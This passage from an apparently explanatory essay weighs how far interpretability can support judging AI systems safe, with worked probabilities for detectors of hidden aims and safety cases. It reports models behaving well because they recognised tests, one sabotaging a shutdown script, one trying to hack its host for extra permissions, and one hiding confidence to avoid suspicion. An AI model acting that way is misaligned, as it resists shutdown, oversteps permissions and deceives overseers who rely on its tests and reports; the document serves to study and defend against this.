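where $q$ is the question without the hint, $c_{\text{hint}}$ is the reasoning written with it and $c_{\text{plain}}$ is the reasoning written without it. If the chance of B is now 65%, then 45 of the 60 points pass through the text and about 15 bypass it. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. In such cases the text is doing real work, and a careful reader might notice that the argument leans towards B without learning why.

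The remaining check is to compare the model's written reasoning with its internal activity. Anthropic's investigators did this in the case of the disguised web address, where the written reasoning and the natural language autoencoder's description of the activity differed on the model's purpose. Such a difference is a good reason to investigate, though either account could be wrong. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activity partly reflects the words the model has just written, so a description of the activity may simply repeat them.

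Doctors have no experience checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal representations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate medical reasoning and found no clinical work that measured how far the two diverged.

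## How much weight should interpretability carry in judging a system safe?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before researchers agree on how far to trust its written reasoning or the tools used to interpret its internal activity. Researchers also disagree about how much the decision should depend on looking inside the model and whether improving those tools is a good use of limited effort.

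### Can inspection become reliable in time?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability can help judge whether a system is safe. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a drug is working. He thinks behaviour alone is poor evidence about deceit, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

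The best objection comes from Amodei's own dates. He bet that interpretability would reach this standard within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He hoped that controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even two full years added to 2027 would fall short of 2030. Anthropic had also found only about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while Amodei thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts, so the search had covered perhaps 3%.

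Amodei also set Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. At the end of 2026, the company still does not treat its tools' descriptions of a model's activity as reliable. Amodei doesn't seem to have changed his mind. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* reports that in a 2026 essay he still presents "model neuroscience" as a way to manage the risk.

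Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but has changed his mind. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people should not expect any field of safety research to make them confident that a model isn't deceptive. He makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, which he doesn't feel able to predict. He is as doubtful about behavioural tests of superintelligent systems as about interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers can't measure how much, and nobody knows how to prove that a deceptive mechanism is absent. He therefore favours several imperfect layers of protection, and thinks a tool that finds deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be a great help as one of them.

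In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind set out what this means for research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends judging methods by practical tasks instead of pursuing a complete account of a network. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness and could have had side effects, so the true rate may not be 8%, but anyone who saw only the 0% would have been far too confident in the model's safety.

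*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that the pursuit of better scores will crowd out the pursuit of understanding. Google DeepMind partly agrees, conceding that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. Orgad and colleagues suggest judging a finding by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which leaves room for both aims. The Sonnet 4.5 result easily meets this standard because it changes how much a developer should trust the tests.

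### Would other work do more good?

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. He most confidently rejected the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. The danger lies in how the features work together, so one that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns.

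An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview supports him. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) recounts that the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions, and that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to rule out steps that were too risky.

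Segerie expected prompting to expose deception sooner than interpretability would. Prompting also helped Nanda's team investigate why a model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down partway through some mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested it believed it had to finish the problems first. The model stopped resisting once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown mattered more. Nanda told Wiblin that the project ended there, without the team using any of its more elaborate methods.

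Sparse autoencoders worked better than Segerie had expected, and he now considers it a little too strong to say that auditing for deception is out of reach. But when he reviewed his post, he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task. The later work on Sonnet 4.5 may be a counterexample, because the ordinary tests had stopped working. Google DeepMind, however, doesn't count that work as mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was a practical application rather than a better understanding of the model.

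In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the goal of mechanistic interpretability. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. They also argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, so it must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The article also describes a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found components that seemed to perform one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

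An overseer who only wants to know whether a model is lying to her doesn't need a summary of everything it can do, so the argument from size proves less than it seems to. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend working with broad patterns of activity, which researchers can strengthen or suppress, instead of individual neurons and circuits. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a hidden aim might affect behaviour in very few situations.

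### Systems that are safer by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. A few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. She still held this view in 2024, when she and her colleagues argued that for many noisy datasets, a large number of models are about equally accurate, so a simple one is likely to be among them.

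The additive pneumonia model, which kept most of the neural networks' advantage, is good evidence for Rudin's view. But the models in her examples predict one outcome from a modest number of meaningful inputs. Google DeepMind sees no sign that inherently interpretable designs will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Rudin's advice could keep a court or hospital from buying a black box it doesn't need, but it would do little to help someone who has to judge a general-purpose agent.

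*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. The paper called it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system gives an answer, and users would be able to question any step of an explanation. But it expected the system's quick, intuitive predictions, which would often be more precise, to remain mostly uninterpretable, like an experienced physicist's sense of how water will flow.

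The argument for safety now depends mainly on how developers would train the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the training data presents most text as something a person claimed, not as a fact, so the system learns to explain why people say things instead of talking like them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

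The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the predictors that training could start from have this pattern, and nothing in the training directly favours it. The system can still show the reasoning behind an answer, but the proof doesn't require anyone to understand that reasoning.

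It is an open question whether real training would satisfy the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues say what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but don't give a finished procedure. Their guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse, and it doesn't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent. A cautious developer would still want to examine the finished system for signs that an assumption had failed.

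### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like the one awaiting release have a hidden aim, and that a detector flags 80% of the models that have one and 5% of those that don't. Of 2,000 such models, 100 have a hidden aim, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 1,900. So 80 of the 175 flagged models, or about 46%, have a hidden aim. Of the 1,825 models the detector doesn't flag, 20 have one, or about 1%.

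In general, if $p$ is the probability before the scan, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

A lower detection rate makes a clean result less reassuring. The table keeps the other two numbers at 5%.

| Hidden aims the detector catches | Probability of an aim after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
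| 80% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 34% | 2.7% |
| 22% | 19% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third row uses roughly the AI investigator's success rate on AuditBench's hardest models. At that rate, a clean result barely changes the original 5%. In the last row, the detector flags both kinds of model equally often, so its results don't change the 5% at all.

Developers don't know the detection rate exactly. If they plant aims in 20 models and the detector catches 16, the true rate for such aims could reasonably be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which puts the probability of an aim after a clean result between 2.4% and 0.3%. Planting aims in more models would narrow that range, but it would not show whether the detector works equally well on aims that nobody planted. If it is equally likely to catch 80% of those or none of them, the probability after a clean result is 3.2%. Even a detector that caught every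 aim of the kind it can detect and never raised a false alarm would lower the probability only to 2.6%, because there would still be an even chance that it can't detect the unplanted aims.

The 5% starting figure is also a guess. Someone who started at 50% would still put the probability of a hidden aim at 17% after a clean result from the original detector.

### When a second check helps

Suppose that a detector of internal activity and a behavioural test each miss 20% of hidden aims. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same models, they still miss 20%, and the second check has added nothing. For two checks that each miss a share $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses,

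$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m=0.2$ and a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 12% of hidden aims, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

Two checks can easily share a weakness. Researchers may have developed both on the same planted aims, or a model that recognises tests may behave well in every one of them. Astral Codex Ten points out that if a copy of a model is used to interpret the original's activity and find out whether it is plotting something, the copy may be plotting too. A different model might not share the original's blind spots, but it might also understand the original less well.

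This is why a weak internal tool can deserve a place among Nanda's layers. Adding a detector that catches only 40% of hidden aims to a behavioural test that catches 80% would reduce the share missed from 20% to 12% if their errors were independent. Adding a second behavioural test that also catches 80% but fails on the same models as the first would leave the share missed at 20%. Researchers can measure the overlap in auditing games by running both checks on the same models and counting the hidden aims that both miss. But extra checks also raise more false alarms, so two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models will together flag nearly 10%.

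### Finding a fault and certifying its absence

In the example with a detection rate of 80%, a flag multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 16, while a clean result divides them by a little less than 5. For a clean result to divide the odds by 16, the detector would have to catch about 94% of hidden aims.

A flag from an interpretability tool also gives investigators something specific to check, which a clean result does not. Mythos Preview came across the answers to a set of questions while working on them. A tool that puts activations into words described the model as planning to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model did just that. Investigators could compare the description with what the model had found and what it then wrote. Even a tool with many false alarms can be useful in this way, because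 a false alarm wastes only the investigators' time.

Certifying that a fault is absent also requires knowing how much of the model the search covered. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. Checking the 1,000 features that look most relevant has the same weakness, because features with harmless descriptions can contribute to deception.

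Interpreting every part of a model might still not be enough to judge it safe. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for using one. A perfectly accurate scan of its current thoughts could therefore miss what it would do if the opportunity arose.

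Certifying a repair is difficult for a similar reason. Nanda described to Wiblin how researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. But if someone mentioned the tower before asking where Barack Obama was born, such a model might also answer Rome. The edit had added a new association strong enough to outweigh the old one, without deleting it. A developer who tries to train away a hidden aim could likewise suppress it and think it was gone. If the training penalises whatever a detector picks up, the model may also come to represent the same concept in a way the detector doesn't pick up, so developers need to keep some detectors out of training.

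Doctors can accept imperfect screening partly because they learn how often it misses cancers. Missed cancers turn up later, and the MASAI trial counted them. If every detector missed an AI system's hidden aim, people might never discover it, or might discover it only when it was too late to correct.

### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues distinguished several kinds, including arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, and that it can be trusted even though it could cause one. The first two don't require knowing what the system is aiming at. Interpretability matters most to the third, which depends on showing that the system has no harmful aims.

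Internal evidence can already support specific claims that researchers have tested by intervening on the model. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, so its developer could conclude that the original score was probably too favourable. That conclusion is useful even if nobody understands most of the model, though further work may revise the explanation behind it. Barez and colleagues describe a case where this happened. One team explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, a second found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

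Claims that a model lacks something should be worded more narrowly. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting, for example, that a search found no deception circuit among the components in the top 10% by estimated influence, rather than that the model has none. A safety case should also report how many planted aims the method detected, how they were planted, how often the method flagged harmless models, and whether the developer had trained against the method. Readers could then work out how much a clean result should change their initial estimate of the risk.

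When detection rates are as low as those on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean scan should barely change an assessment of whether a system is safe. It would justify very little access beyond what the system's other safeguards already make safe. A confirmed sign of a hidden aim, however, would be reason enough to delay a release.
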